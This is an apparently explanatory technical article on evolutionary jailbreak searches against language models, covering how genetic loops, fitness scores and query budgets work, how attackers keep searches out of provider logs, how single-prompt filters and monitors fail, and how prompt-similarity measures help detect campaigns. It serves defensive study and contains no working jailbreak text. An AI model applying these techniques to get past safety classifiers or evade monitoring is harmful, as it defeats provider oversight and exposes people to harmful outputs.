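# Evolutionary prompt attacks on language models and how to detect them

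## What an evolving prompt attack is

An evolving prompt attack is an automated search for text that gets a language model to do what its developer trained it not to do. The attacker starts with a set of candidate prompts, tests them, keeps those that came closest to working, makes new versions of them and tests again. The method relies on volume and selection, so no single prompt has to be clever. The volume also makes the attack easier to detect, because a search against a live service usually leaves hundreds of related prompts in the provider's logs, and a defender who looks at them together can notice patterns that don't show in any single prompt.

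### How a service answers, and when it refuses

When a user sends a chatbot a question, the model receives other text along with it. The developer's standing instructions, called the system prompt, usually come first. They might tell the model that it is a helpful financial assistant, an example from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST. Many applications then add outside material, such as search results, an email or rows from a database. The model receives all of this as one run of text. Vassilev and colleagues trace many of the security problems of such applications to the fact that instructions and data share a channel, so text that came in as data can act as an instruction. Databases have had a similar flaw for decades, which attackers exploit by typing commands into fields meant for names or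 dates.

The first round of training, on very large amounts of text, gives a model some abilities its developer wants and some the developer doesn't. Further training, on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of the model's replies, teaches it among other things to refuse harmful requests. A refusal is typically a short apology and little else. Refusing is a learned tendency, not a rule in the code, so it is most reliable for requests that resemble those in the safety training. Vassilev and colleagues describe one broad class of attacks as a search for inputs that fall outside the range of the safety training but that the model can still understand. Many providers therefore add separate classifiers, which are smaller models or specially prompted ones. These score the user's prompt or the model's reply and block whatever scores too high. An attacker has to get past both the model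 and any such classifiers, and "target model" below means all of them together.

A jailbreak is a prompt that draws out an answer the model's safety training should have made it refuse. The person typing is the attacker. In a prompt injection, the person typing is more often the victim. Somebody else has hidden instructions in an email or a web page, and the model follows them when it reads the page during a legitimate task. Usage of the term "prompt injection" varies a good deal. MITRE's *LLM Prompt Injection*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, covers any malicious prompt that makes a model act in unintended ways, whoever supplied it. The narrower meaning, close to MITRE's sub-entry *Indirect*, is more useful to a defender because it separates attacks that users send from those they receive.

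### What the attacker can see

Outsiders mostly have black-box access, which means they can send prompts and read replies but cannot inspect the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or its internal computation. Vassilev and colleagues point out that the level of access varies. Some services let a caller set how random the replies should be, or return the probability that the model gave to each piece of text, and a search can use both. A provider can withdraw these options, but doing so would inconvenience the honest developers who rely on them.

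An attacker can still run a search using only the plain replies. A flat refusal, a vague half-answer and full compliance are different results, and the attacker can rank them or have another language model do it. Vassilev and colleagues describe automated set-ups in which one model writes the prompts, the target model answers and a judge model scores the answers. These need only query access to each model, and nobody has to revise a prompt by hand. Trying again is also ordinary practice, and MITRE's *LLM Prompt Crafting* includes iterating on a prompt until it works consistently.

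Evolutionary search is one way to organise the retries, and its terms come from biology. Suppose a baker who wants a better loaf starts with ten recipes, her population. She bakes them all, and her customers give each loaf a score, which is that recipe's fitness. She drops the worst seven recipes and replaces them with new ones based on those she kept. Some new recipes make a small change to an old one, such as a longer rise (mutation), and others combine the flour from one with the oven settings from another (crossover). One round of baking, scoring and replacing is a generation. The attacker does the same with prompts, and fitness measures how well a prompt gets the target model to comply.

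A refusal protects the service for that one query, but the attacker also learns from it which variant to discard. A provider can't do much about this short of answering nobody. The attacker may also run the whole search on an openly released model, on private hardware, and bring only the finished prompts to the commercial service. The failed variants then never reach the provider, so its logs contain little evidence of the search. Vassilev and colleagues note that some optimised prompts do carry over from open models to closed ones.

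### What people mean by a prompt virus

The term "prompt virus" has no agreed definition. In one use, the virus is a prompt template, a reusable text into which the attacker can insert different harmful requests. The template mutates, and the model's safeguards act as natural selection because versions that the model refuses are eliminated. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2025) built an attack on this analogy in *LLM-Virus*, with the template as the genetic material and the target model as the host. This kind of virus doesn't spread by itself, since the attacker or the attacker's program sends every prompt.

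Other writers use the term for a prompt that copies itself from one application to another, much like a computer virus or worm. MITRE's *LLM Prompt Self-Replication* defines the technique as a prompt injection that causes a model to repeat the prompt in its output, typically along with other malicious instructions, so that it can reach further models. For example, an email assistant might read such a prompt in a message and copy it into a reply, which another assistant then reads. Lee and Tiwari (2024) introduced an attack of this kind, called Prompt Infection, for systems in which several models work together. Schneier's *LLM Prompt Injection Worm* quotes the abstract of the paper on Morris II, a research worm that works on the same principle.

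A prompt can also evolve to spread between AI agents, which are models that act through tools. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) searched for instructions that would make one agent persuade others of an idea and get them to pass it on. They could not predict which wording would spread, so they had a language model mutate a pool of candidates over successive generations, with fitness measured by success at spreading. The resulting ideas spread in a small team of coding agents that edited files and messaged each other, though harmful ideas spread less well than benign ones. The researchers call the risk "real but currently limited". A monitor that looked only for prompts getting better at avoiding refusals could miss this kind of search.

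Malicious software that carries a model's weights from machine to machine is a different threat. It calls for ordinary network security defences, so the analysis below does not cover it. Anthropic examined this threat in a report of 12 October 2026, but according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, the report did not show that a small model can copy itself unaided across consumer devices. The analysis below mostly covers templates that mutate under selection, and discusses self-copying prompts where detecting them requires different methods.

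### Why judging one prompt at a time falls short

A typical safety filter scores a single prompt, or a single conversation, and then moves on to the next. Take a filter that blocks 95% of some attacker's variants, and suppose for the moment that every variant has the same independent chance. The chance that at least one of $n$ attempts gets through is

$$1 - 0.95^{n}.$$

If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of getting past the filter, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 92% after 50 attempts and almost 100% after 300. The attacker needs only one prompt to get through, so the attack can succeed even though the filter may have blocked about 285 of those 300 prompts.

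The variants are not independent, and assuming they are can overstate or understate the attack's chance of success. They share features, so a filter that reliably detects one of those features may stop all 300. But the search breeds new variants from the ones that got furthest, so the chance of success can rise from one generation to the next. A block rate measured on a fixed collection of known jailbreaks is therefore a poor guide to how well the filter will hold up against a search that adapts to it. The provider could make the filter stricter, but that would also block more nurses who ask about overdoses and novelists who ask about poisons.

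A single-prompt filter judges each prompt separately, so it treats the three-hundredth variant exactly as it treated the first, even if it blocked everything in between. Limiting the number of blocked prompts per account helps somewhat, until the attacker opens more accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes monitors that score one context at a time as "structurally blind" to misuse that shows only in aggregate. It cites an operation that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, in which attackers used the company's coding agent against thirty targets by giving it small tasks that looked like routine defensive work. Anthropic identified the misuse by combining evidence from separate sessions. In their own experiments, Brown and colleagues split hacking tasks into innocent-looking pieces and gave each piece to an agent with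 a fresh context, as if it belonged to a separate account. At modest false-positive rates, a standard monitor caught this attack only 20% of the time, but it caught practically every attack that split the task within one conversation.

In that experiment, Brown and colleagues hid a task by dividing it, whereas an evolutionary search repeats the same attempt many times, and many of its prompts look suspicious on their own. In a more relevant two-month exercise, testers tried to defeat the team's improved monitor, which compares activity across accounts. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because the attackers reused variants of the same attack from account to account. *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* reports that in 2026 Davies and colleagues got past even the strongest single-prompt safeguards with an automated iterative attack, and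 called for providers to monitor prompts in batches as well.

### Keeping a memory of earlier queries

The alternative is stateful monitoring, in which the provider keeps some record of past queries, compares each new query with that record, and acts on the combined evidence. The aim is to detect a campaign, meaning all the queries that serve one attack, whichever accounts send them.

The idea is older than today's chatbots. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) is about classifiers that attackers try to fool with specially altered inputs. Earlier research had assumed that a defence must examine each input separately. Chen and colleagues observed that an attacker without access to the model's internals has to build such an input through a sequence of queries, and that a defender who keeps a history of those queries can try to recognise that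 sequence.

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) describes the usual parts of such a defence: the classifier it protects, a store of past queries, a method for turning queries into features and measuring the distance between them, and a threshold. If a new query is more similar to a stored one than the threshold allows, the service rejects it or bans the account. One defence of this type, Blacklight, reduced the success rate of leading black-box attacks to as low as 0%.

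Blacklight protects image classifiers, and the figure may not carry over to prompts. Successive versions of an attacked picture may differ only by slight changes in the pixels, while a language model can rewrite a prompt until almost none of the original words remain. Even for classifiers, Chen and colleagues presented their defence together with a class of attacks designed to bypass it.

Davies and colleagues called for monitoring in batches. A provider can do this by using a statistical test to check whether a whole collection of prompts differs from attack-free traffic, without matching new queries against old ones. But a few hundred attack prompts among millions of harmless ones barely change the collection's overall statistics, so a defender does better with something more specific to look for.

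Three signals can reveal an evolutionary search. First, the variants tend to resemble their parents, because mutation and crossover keep much of what worked. Second, the prompts change rapidly, since a program can write, send and score them far faster than a person can. Third, fitness rises over the generations if the search is working, so refusals become rarer and the replies go further towards what the attacker wants.

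None of these signs is strong evidence of an attack by itself. A company that drafts its customer letters from one template sends near-identical prompts all day, any automated application can send prompts quickly, and a student who meets an over-cautious refusal will reword the question until the model answers. Closely related prompts that arrive at machine speed and are refused less and less often are much harder to explain as ordinary use. A safety tester running the same kind of search with permission would also produce them, and the provider could not tell from the prompts alone whether it was dealing with a tester or an attacker.

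## How a genetic search improves prompts over generations

The prompts in an evolutionary attack resemble one another, arrive quickly and are refused less often over time because of how the search works, so a defender needs to understand its loop in some detail. Developers also use this loop to improve harmless prompts, with tools such as EvoPrompt and GEPA, and an attacker has to change little except how prompts are scored. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), a taxonomy of jailbreaks, distinguishes genetic algorithms, which keep a population of prompts, from attacks in which a language model repeatedly rewrites one prompt after reading the replies.

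### One turn of the loop

Standard genetic algorithms start from random candidates. Random text would rarely jailbreak a language model, so most attackers start from jailbreaks that other people have written and posted online. Yu and colleagues tested how much the starting prompts matter to their attack, LLM-Virus, on part of HarmBench, a public set of 400 harmful requests. The success rate was 80.8% with the full method, 71.5% without crossover, 66.9% without mutation, and 59.2% without the careful choice of starting prompts.

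The attacker's program then tests the population. It puts a harmful test question into each candidate, sends the combined prompt to the target model and stores the reply. It then converts each reply into a number called the fitness. Most models generate text partly at random, so a single test is unreliable because the same prompt can fail once and work the next time.

Selection uses these numbers to choose parents. In roulette-wheel selection, a candidate with fitness $f_i$ becomes a parent with probability

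$$p_i = \frac{f_i}{\sum_j f_j},$$

so a prompt that scores twice as high breeds twice as often. In tournament selection, the program draws a few candidates at random and takes the best of them, as in *GAS-Leak-LLM* (2026), an attack that evolves suffixes (strings added to the end of a harmful question). Many programs also copy the best few candidates unchanged into the next generation. This is elitism, and it guarantees that the search never loses its best prompt to an unlucky mutation.

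The simplest kind of crossover, one-point crossover, cuts both parents at the same place and joins the front of one to the back of the other. A cut at a random point can garble a sentence, so newer attacks exchange whole paragraphs or have a language model merge the two texts. Mutation then introduces wording that neither parent had by making a small change to the child, such as replacing a word with a synonym, deleting a word or having a model paraphrase the whole text.

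Most of these changes make a prompt worse. *ToxSearch* (Shelar and Desell) evolved questions that draw insulting or abusive replies from a model, and compared ten kinds of mutation and two kinds of crossover over ten runs. For all twelve, the average child scored 0.06 to 0.18 lower than the parents it was measured against, on a scale from 0 to 1. So the improvement has to come from selection, which discards most children and keeps the few that happen to score higher. Small word swaps were the best use of a limited budget. Replacing a word with its opposite gave an unusable prompt less than 5% of the time, compared with 44% for a method that showed a model the ten best prompts so far and asked for another.

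The loop ends when a candidate is good enough or the budget runs out. A candidate may count as good enough if a judge's score passes a threshold, as in *LASH* (2026), or simply if the target model doesn't refuse.

### Eight sentences and an advertisement filter

In an example with invented numbers, a trader advertises umbrellas on a website whose filter adds up word weights and blocks any advertisement that reaches 1.0. "Free" weighs 0.5. "Guaranteed", "bargain" and "hurry" weigh 0.4 each, "cheap", "buy" and "now" 0.3 each, and "sale" 0.2. All other words weigh nothing, and a word that appears twice counts twice. The website shows the trader the total.

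The trader's program holds eight sentences, and a sentence's fitness is 1 minus its filter score. After each round, the program keeps the four fittest sentences and replaces the other four with children. Crossover at the comma produces two of the children, and changing a single word produces the other two. Every sentence must still mention umbrellas, because otherwise the easiest way past the filter would be an empty advertisement.

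| Sentence | Parents and change | Text | Filter score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Generation 1** | | | |
| A1 | start | Buy umbrellas on sale now, hurry while stocks last | 1.2 |
| A2 | start | Cheap umbrellas on sale now, free gift with every order | 1.3 |
| A3 | start | Hurry to our umbrella sale, bargain prices guaranteed | 1.4 |
| A4 | start | Buy bargain umbrellas now, second one free | 1.5 |
| A5 | start | Guaranteed bargain umbrellas, buy one and get one free | 1.6 |
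| A6 | start | Free umbrella sale now, cheap prices guaranteed | 1.7 |
| A7 | start | Buy cheap umbrellas now, free delivery guaranteed | 1.8 |
| A8 | start | Hurry for cheap umbrellas now, free delivery guaranteed | 1.9 |
| **Generation 2** (keeps A1, A2, A3, A4) | | | |
| B1 | A3 × A2 | Hurry to our umbrella sale, free gift with every order | 1.1 |
| B2 | A2 × A3 | Cheap umbrellas on sale now, bargain prices guaranteed | 1.6 |
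| B3 | A1, "sale" → "offer" | Buy umbrellas on offer now, hurry while stocks last | 1.0 |
| B4 | A4, "now" → "today" | Buy bargain umbrellas today, second one free | 1.2 |
| **Generation 3** (keeps B3, B1, A1, B4) | | | |
| C1 | B3 × B1 | Buy umbrellas on offer now, free gift with every order | 1.1 |
| C2 | B1 × B3 | Hurry to our umbrella sale, hurry while stocks last | 1.0 |
| C3 | B3, "buy" → "find" | Find umbrellas on offer now, hurry while stocks last | 0.7 |
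| C4 | B1, "hurry" → "welcome" | Welcome to our umbrella sale, free gift with every order | 0.7 |
| **Generation 4** (keeps C3, C4, B3, C2) | | | |
| D1 | C4 × C3 | Welcome to our umbrella sale, hurry while stocks last | 0.6 |
| D2 | C3 × C4 | Find umbrellas on offer now, free gift with every order | 0.8 |
| D3 | C3, "hurry" → "only" | Find umbrellas on offer now, only while stocks last | 0.3 |
| D4 | C4, "sale" → "bargain" | Welcome to our umbrella bargain, free gift with every order | 0.9 |

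The average filter score of the eight sentences in each generation falls from 1.55 to 1.29, then to 1.00 and 0.75. The filter blocks all eight in the first two generations, but two get through in the third and six in the fourth. The winner, D3, descends from A1 through three single-word changes, which leave six of the nine words the same.

Crossover has a limited role here. A2 and A3 have a combined score of 2.7, and so do their children B1 and B2, because the filter only adds up word weights and crossover just moves words between sentences. Crossover can bring the lower-scoring halves together in one sentence, but only mutation can introduce a harmless word that none of the sentences already contained. Language models don't add up words like this, and two framings may work together where neither works alone. That would fit the loss Yu and colleagues saw when they turned crossover off.

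### What the fitness score measures

Real services rarely show users a filter score, so the attacker has to build a fitness score from whatever the service returns. Published attacks mostly use four kinds of measurement, which need quite different levels of access.

The most informative one is the probability that the target model would begin its reply with a compliant opening. A model produces text one piece (a token) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. If the wanted opening consists of the tokens $y_1,\dots,y_m$, the fitness of a prompt $p$ is

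$$f(p)=\sum_{k=1}^{m}\log P(y_k\mid p,\,y_1,\dots,y_{k-1}).$$

This score measures progress that isn't visible in the model's replies. If a prompt raises the chance of a compliant opening from one in a million to one in a thousand, the model still refuses almost every time, but the prompt's fitness is much higher. However, the attacker needs the probability the model assigns to a chosen text, which usually means having the model's weights.

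An attacker with black-box access can instead compare the model's reply with the kind of answer they want. An embedding model turns both texts into lists of numbers, and fitness is the similarity of the two lists. The embedding model runs on the attacker's own computer, so each test takes one query to the target model. The attacker needs a sample answer, however, and a refusal that discusses the topic at length may score too high.

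A judge model can also rate the reply, either with a yes or no or with a grade. Shelar and Desell used Google's Perspective API, a comment moderation service that rates a text's toxicity from 0 to 1. Selection also favors prompts whose replies the judge mistakenly rates highly, so a long search may end with prompts that are good at fooling the judge.

The fourth measurement suits templates meant to work with many different requests. The attacker tries the template with several test questions and uses the share that succeed as the template's fitness. With ten questions, a yes-or-no judge gives eleven possible scores instead of two, but each candidate requires ten queries.

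Attackers also combine these signals. Sun and Karafili, in *An Evolutionary Black-Box Framework for Adversarial Prompt Generation in Large Language Models*, score each prompt by summing three terms. The first, weighted 0.8, is a guard model's estimate of how harmful the exchange is. The second, weighted 0.2, is the prompt's similarity to the original request, which keeps mutations on topic. The third is a small bonus for wording typical of helpful answers.

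### When all candidates score alike

If the umbrella website had shown the trader only "blocked" or "accepted", all eight starting sentences would have had the same fitness, even though A1 was much closer to acceptance than A8. The roulette formula would then have given every candidate the same chance of selection, $1/N$ in a population of $N$, and the search would have drifted at random until a child happened to be accepted. The same happens to a jailbreak search when the target model refuses everything in the same words. If a service explains its refusals, or refuses some variants more softly than others, the attacker can estimate which failed prompts are closer to succeeding and select those for the next generation.

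Scores can also level out later, once the descendants of one successful prompt have taken over the population. These prompts are so similar that crossover between them produces nothing new, and small mutations no longer help. Sun and Karafili ran one especially difficult request for 64 generations against Llama 2, Meta's 2023 open model. Fitness rose early and then stayed flat for increasingly long stretches, which is partly why they cap their searches at eight generations. An early version of ToxSearch with a fixed population size quickly settled on a single topic and never found toxic replies.

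The remedies all add variety. Sun and Karafili add new candidates to the population after every generation. *Reasoning as an Attack Surface* (2026) adjusts the mutation rate to recent progress, so that the search can make bigger changes when it stalls without wasting queries on noise while it is improving. ToxSearch breeds from more of the weaker prompts if its best score hasn't changed in five generations, and favors the strong ones if a line fitted to the average scores over that period slopes downward. An attack log may therefore contain periods without improvement, followed by a burst of stranger variants.

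### From Open Sesame to LLM-Virus

Two attacks from 2023 set the pattern for later ones. Open Sesame, by Lapid, Langberg and Sipper, evolved a suffix and compared the embedding of the model's reply with that of a wanted answer, so it needed only the model's replies. AutoDAN, by Liu and colleagues, evolved readable jailbreak texts through crossover between paragraphs and sentences and mutation of words, and used the probability of a compliant opening as fitness. That score requires probabilities from inside the target model, so AutoDAN is not a black-box method, although some descriptions call it one.

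GPTFuzzer took its method from software testing, where a fuzzer feeds a program mutated inputs until something breaks. It starts from human-written templates, has a language model expand, shorten or otherwise rework them, and uses a classifier to identify which results worked. Shelar and Desell cite success rates above 85% on ChatGPT and Llama 2. The experiments used only 100 harmful questions, according to Yu and colleagues.

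LLM-Virus also evolves templates, in three stages with names from epidemiology. In Strain Collection, the attacker selects published jailbreak templates that are short, differ from one another, and draw no refusal from the target model when sent without a question. Local Evolution then runs the genetic loop on a small set of test questions, using OpenAI's GPT-4o for crossover and mutation. Yu and colleagues chose these questions by grouping the full set by meaning and taking the one nearest the centre of each group, which gave them 2.5% of the total. In Generalized Infection, the attacker tests the evolved templates on the full set.

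The formal objective is to find a set of templates $J$ that maximises

$$\frac{1}{|J|}\sum_{j\in J}\sum_{i=1}^{|D|}E(j,q_i)\;+\;\sum_{k}\alpha_k f_k(J).$$

Here $D$ is the set of harmful questions, and $E(j,q_i)$ equals 1 if template $j$ gets question $q_i$ answered and 0 otherwise. The first term is therefore the average number of questions that a template gets answered. The functions $f_k$ measure the three qualities from Strain Collection, and the weights $\alpha_k$ set their importance, with a negative weight for length because shorter is better. The program ranks the templates by success rate and uses the other measures to break ties, without ever computing this sum.

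Over ten generations, the population's average success rate on the small question set rose from 54.6% to 100% against GPT-3.5 Turbo, but only from 11.5% to 26.9% against GPT-4o and from 20.8% to 29.3% against Claude 3.5. Most prompts still failed against GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 at the end, so a defender who expected refusals to disappear as an attack progressed would have missed those two searches.

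### Later designs, and searches that keep several species

In Sun and Karafili's framework, each candidate has a block of irrelevant text, a template containing the harmful request, and a second block of irrelevant text. Crossover swaps these blocks between parents. Mutation changes single words, at half the usual rate for words in the request. They also tested an evolution strategy, which resembles the genetic algorithm but has no crossover, breeds from the two best prompts, and mutates more heavily. It did slightly better than the genetic algorithm in most of their tests.

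*FORGEDAN* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has no crossover either. It applies eleven kinds of mutation, from altering characters to reordering sentences, and scores each reply by its similarity to a known harmful answer. Before querying the target model, it discards any variant that has drifted too far from the original template. This keeps the harmful meaning intact, but it also makes every prompt in the campaign resemble that template, which helps a defender who compares prompts.

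*Evolving Jailbreaks* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces EvoJail, an attack that evolves schemes for encoding a request rather than the request's wording. The encoded request looks meaningless until the target model decodes it. Each candidate consists of a short description of the scheme, an encoding program, a decoding program and a template. A language model writes new schemes from one or two parents, using records of whether those parents did better or worse than their own parents. EvoJail aims for both a high success rate and fluent replies. Because one scheme may be better on the first goal and another on the second, EvoJail keeps the schemes that no other scheme beats on both.

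In *LASH*, a candidate is a list of weights that set how much each of several known jailbreaks contributes to a blended prompt. Mutation changes the weights, and a separate component writes the prompt. Two candidates with nearly the same weights may therefore produce prompts with rather different wording.

Most of these searches look for the best prompt and tend to end up with many copies of the same idea. Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Diversifying Toxicity Search in Large Language Models Through Speciation*, changed ToxSearch to maintain several distinct groups of prompts, which they call species. The program measures the distance between two prompts by their meaning (70%) and the kind of toxic reply they produce (30%). A prompt close to the best member of a species joins it, and outliers go into a reserve, where they can start new species. Each species holds at most 25 prompts. If a species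 has bred for seven generations without progress, the program stops breeding from it and uses the queries elsewhere.

Shelar and Desell started from 100 questions and ran 50 generations against Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Runs ended with 12 to 28 species, and the highest toxicity score was about 0.73, compared with 0.47 for the search without species. Only the very highest scores improved; the 95th percentile hardly differed (0.30 against 0.31). This result is preliminary because the study used only five runs per version, one target model and one toxicity rater. If it holds up, a single campaign could look like about twenty unrelated groups of prompts in the logs.

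*REPRO* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) matters mainly for its low query count. It uses a 7-billion-parameter model on one consumer graphics card to analyse each refusal, pick a strategy to counter it and merge prompts from different strategies. Alotaibi and Ahmed describe this merging by a language model as the first of its kind in attack research, although LLM-Virus already had a model merge two parent templates.

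| Design | What a candidate is | How candidates vary | Fitness | Access to the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Sesame | Suffix | Crossover and mutation of the suffix | Similarity of the reply to a wanted answer | Replies |
| AutoDAN | Readable jailbreak text | Paragraph and sentence crossover, word changes, rephrasing | Probability of a compliant opening | Token probabilities |
| GPTFuzzer | Reusable template | Rewriting by a language model | Classifier's verdict | Replies |
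| LLM-Virus, by Yu and colleagues | Reusable template | Merging and rewriting by a language model | Success rate over test questions | Replies |
| Framework by Sun and Karafili | Template between two blocks of filler | Exchange of blocks, word changes | Guard model's score, similarity to the request, small bonus | Replies |
| FORGEDAN, by Cheng and colleagues | Template placed before the request | Eleven mutations, no crossover | Similarity of the reply to a wanted answer | Replies |
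| EvoJail, by Hong and colleagues | Encoding scheme with a template | New schemes written by a language model | Success rate and fluency of the reply | Replies |
| *LASH* | Mixing weights over known jailbreaks | Changes to the weights | Judge's score | Replies |
| ToxSearch, by Shelar and Desell | Plain question | Ten mutations, two crossovers | Toxicity of the reply | Replies |
| REPRO, by Alotaibi and Ahmed | Complete prompt | Merging and rewriting by a language model | Judge's score | Replies |

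### Success rates, and why they don't form a ranking

On HarmBench, Yu and colleagues report success rates of 71.8% on the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, 60.5% on the largest Llama 2 model, 29.3% on the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and 1.5% on Claude 2. A non-evolutionary attack in the same comparison reached 54.8% on that version of GPT-4. In 2025, Cheng and colleagues reported 98.3% on Gemma 2 9B, 87.5% on Qwen2.5 7B and 58.7% on DeepSeek-V3. In Sun and Karafili's tests, the genetic algorithm got past 99% of refusals by Llama 3.2 1B but only 23.5% of those by Llama 2 7B when both models used their default system prompts. REPRO reached 100% on each of its 36 targets, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.1. Most of the models in these experiments are small or old by the standards of October 2026.

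AutoDAN's results show why these numbers can't be reliably ranked against each other. Against the same model, the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, its success rate is 0.5% in one table by Yu and colleagues and 60.8% in another. The first table uses HarmBench questions and a classifier to judge the replies. The second uses AdvBench, a different set of harmful requests, and counts any reply without a typical refusal phrase as a success. Sun and Karafili switched off AutoDAN's rephrasing step and got 37.9% and 61.3% for its two versions.

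The measured success rate can double depending on how success is defined. On AdvBench, LLM-Virus has a 74% success rate against GPT-4 when any reply without a refusal phrase counts as a success, but 36.5% when GPT-4o judges the replies. The refusal-phrase test counts harmless rambling and unusually worded refusals as successes too. Sun and Karafili also use a refusal-phrase test and acknowledge this weakness. Without a system prompt, their Llama 2 was scored as failing on 65.3% of the harmful texts before any attack had modified them. With the default system prompt, that figure was 0.9%.

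Sun and Karafili may not have tested their method and AutoDAN on the same questions. They write that they used a different AdvBench file for this comparison, but the success rates they report for their own method match those from the original file, and so do the running times, down to the second.

Alotaibi and Ahmed warn against reading their results as a ranking, because they copied their competitors' rates from papers that used different judges, budgets and model versions. They also caution that REPRO uses the same judge to guide its search and to determine success, and that the search stops at the first success. Its 100% rate therefore means that the search always found something the judge accepted within the allowed number of rounds. For EvoJail there is hardly a rate to compare, because Hong and colleagues mainly report hypervolume, which measures how good the surviving schemes are on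 both goals together. EvoJail had the best hypervolume in 15 of 18 tests.

A defender usually learns more by comparing results within one experiment, either from the same model with and without the attack or from the first and last generations.

### How many queries a search sends

The loop also determines how much traffic an attack produces. If each of $G$ generations contains $N$ prompts, and the program tries every prompt with $m$ test questions, the number of queries to the target model is

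$$Q = G \times N \times m.$$

Ten generations of 20 prompts with five test questions each make $10 \times 20 \times 5 = 1{,}000$ queries. This is an upper limit for the search itself. A program that remembers the scores of the $K$ prompts it carries over tests only the new ones, which brings the total down to

$$m\,[N+(G-1)(N-K)].$$

The umbrella trader, who kept four sentences of eight each time, sent 20 advertisements instead of 32. Stopping at the first success saves more.

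LLM-Virus runs ten generations of ten templates and tests each template on ten questions (2.5% of HarmBench), so its search also sends about 1,000 queries. The final evaluation then inserts all 400 questions into each of the ten surviving templates, which adds another 4,000. About four fifths of the queries therefore reach the target model after the evolution has finished. These queries consist of ten fixed texts with different questions inserted, so they should be far easier to recognise than the search queries.

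Yu and colleagues give a formula for the total number of model calls,

$$n_q = N\,[\,G\,(2+|D_r|)+|D|\,],$$

where $D_r$ is the small question set. For HarmBench this comes to 5,200. The 2 stands for one crossover and one mutation per new template, 200 calls in all, and these go to GPT-4o, so the provider of the target model never sees them. The formula also counts only one call per test, although something must judge each reply as well. In the HarmBench runs that was a separate classifier, and its 5,000 or so judgments would not reach the target's provider either. Yu and colleagues estimate that the small question set cuts the number of calls to about 2.5% of what a search on the full set would need. Their own formula gives about 12% (5,200 against 44,200), because the final exam costs the same either way.

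Attacks that evolve a new prompt for every harmful request have smaller budgets per request. Sun and Karafili's eight generations of ten prompts allow about 80 queries, or 112 for their evolution strategy with its population of 14, plus the queries needed to test the newcomers. FORGEDAN's five rounds of ten prompts allow 50, so an attacker who ran it on all 520 requests in AdvBench could send up to 26,000 queries. EvoJail creates ten new schemes in each of 20 rounds and tries each of the 200 on a set of questions. ToxSearch uses all twelve of its operators on two or three parents at a time, which produces 22 to 36 children per generation and requires roughly 1,200 to 1,900 queries per run, or fewer if the program rejects some children as unusable.

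REPRO needed a median of 24 queries per request in a test of 211 requests across five target models. Alotaibi and Ahmed compare this with up to 10,000 queries for an earlier random search that relied on token probabilities. The median doesn't show how long the longest searches ran, but half of the searches would end before a monitor had seen 25 related prompts.

Where the target model runs also affects what the provider sees. Sun and Karafili's program ran more than 250,000 fitness evaluations, each using one query, but the targets were open models that they hosted themselves. OpenAI would have seen only the finished prompts that they later tried on its models. Shelar and Desell likewise ran both the model that wrote the prompts and the model under attack on their own machines. In an attack on a live service, the relevant count for a monitor includes every test sent to the target model, but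 not the rewriting and judging that the attacker does elsewhere.

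## Measuring whether two prompts are variants of each other

A provider that wants to find a campaign in its logs must first decide how similar two prompts have to be to count as related. Several measures of similarity are in common use, and the same pair can count as related under one and unrelated under another.

### Shared word sequences and edit distance

One simple method cuts each text into overlapping sequences of $w$ words and counts how many sequences the two texts share. With $w=2$, "hurry while stocks last" gives three: "hurry while", "while stocks" and "stocks last". If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of sequences in two prompts, their Jaccard similarity is

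$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|},$$

the number of sequences in both prompts divided by the number in at least one. It ranges from 0 to 1.

Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into the other. It can count words or characters. Let $d(i,j)$ be the distance between the first $i$ words of one text and the first $j$ words of the other, with $d(i,0)=i$ and $d(0,j)=j$. A program then fills in a table with the rule

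$$d(i,j)=\min\{\,d(i-1,j)+1,\;\; d(i,j-1)+1,\;\; d(i-1,j-1)+c\,\},$$

where $c$ is 0 if word $i$ of the first text equals word $j$ of the second, and 1 otherwise. The last cell holds the answer.

The umbrella advertisements from the filter example show how the two measures differ. A1 and B3 are the same except that "offer" replaces "sale". Each sentence has eight word pairs. The swap changes the two pairs that contain the word, so the sentences share six of ten distinct pairs and $J=6/10=0.6$. The edit distance is 1.

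B1 is a crossover child, with its opening from A3 and its ending from A2. It shares four word pairs with A2, out of 14, and four with A3, out of 12. Those similarities, 0.29 and 0.33, are low even though eight of B1's nine word pairs come from one parent or the other. The only new pair is "sale free", where the two halves meet. A defender who expects crossover should therefore also measure the fraction of a new prompt's word pairs that appear in at least one of two earlier prompts, which here is 8/9.

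The umbrella population contains no full rewording, so this example uses a new sentence with the same message as A1: "Brollies are reduced today, so order before we run out."

| Pair | Relation | Jaccard similarity (word pairs) | Edit distance (words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 and B3 | One word swapped | 6/10 = 0.60 | 1 |
| A2 and B1 | Parent and crossover child | 4/14 = 0.29 | 5 |
| A3 and B1 | Parent and crossover child | 4/12 = 0.33 | 5 |
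| A1 and the new sentence | Full rewording | 0 | 10 |
| A1 and A8 | Two separate starting sentences | 0 | 8 |

Neither measure identifies the rewording as a variant of A1. The rewording is even further from A1 in edit distance than A8 is, although A8 shares only the product and a few words with A1.

The measures also fail on different changes. Swapping the two halves of A2 gives a word-level edit distance of 10, the maximum for ten words, but the Jaccard similarity is still 0.8. Changing one character in every word of A1 leaves no word pairs in common, so the Jaccard similarity is 0, but the character-level edit distance is only 9 in a text of 50 characters. Jaccard similarity therefore suits attacks that move blocks of text, and character-level edit distance suits those that change spelling.

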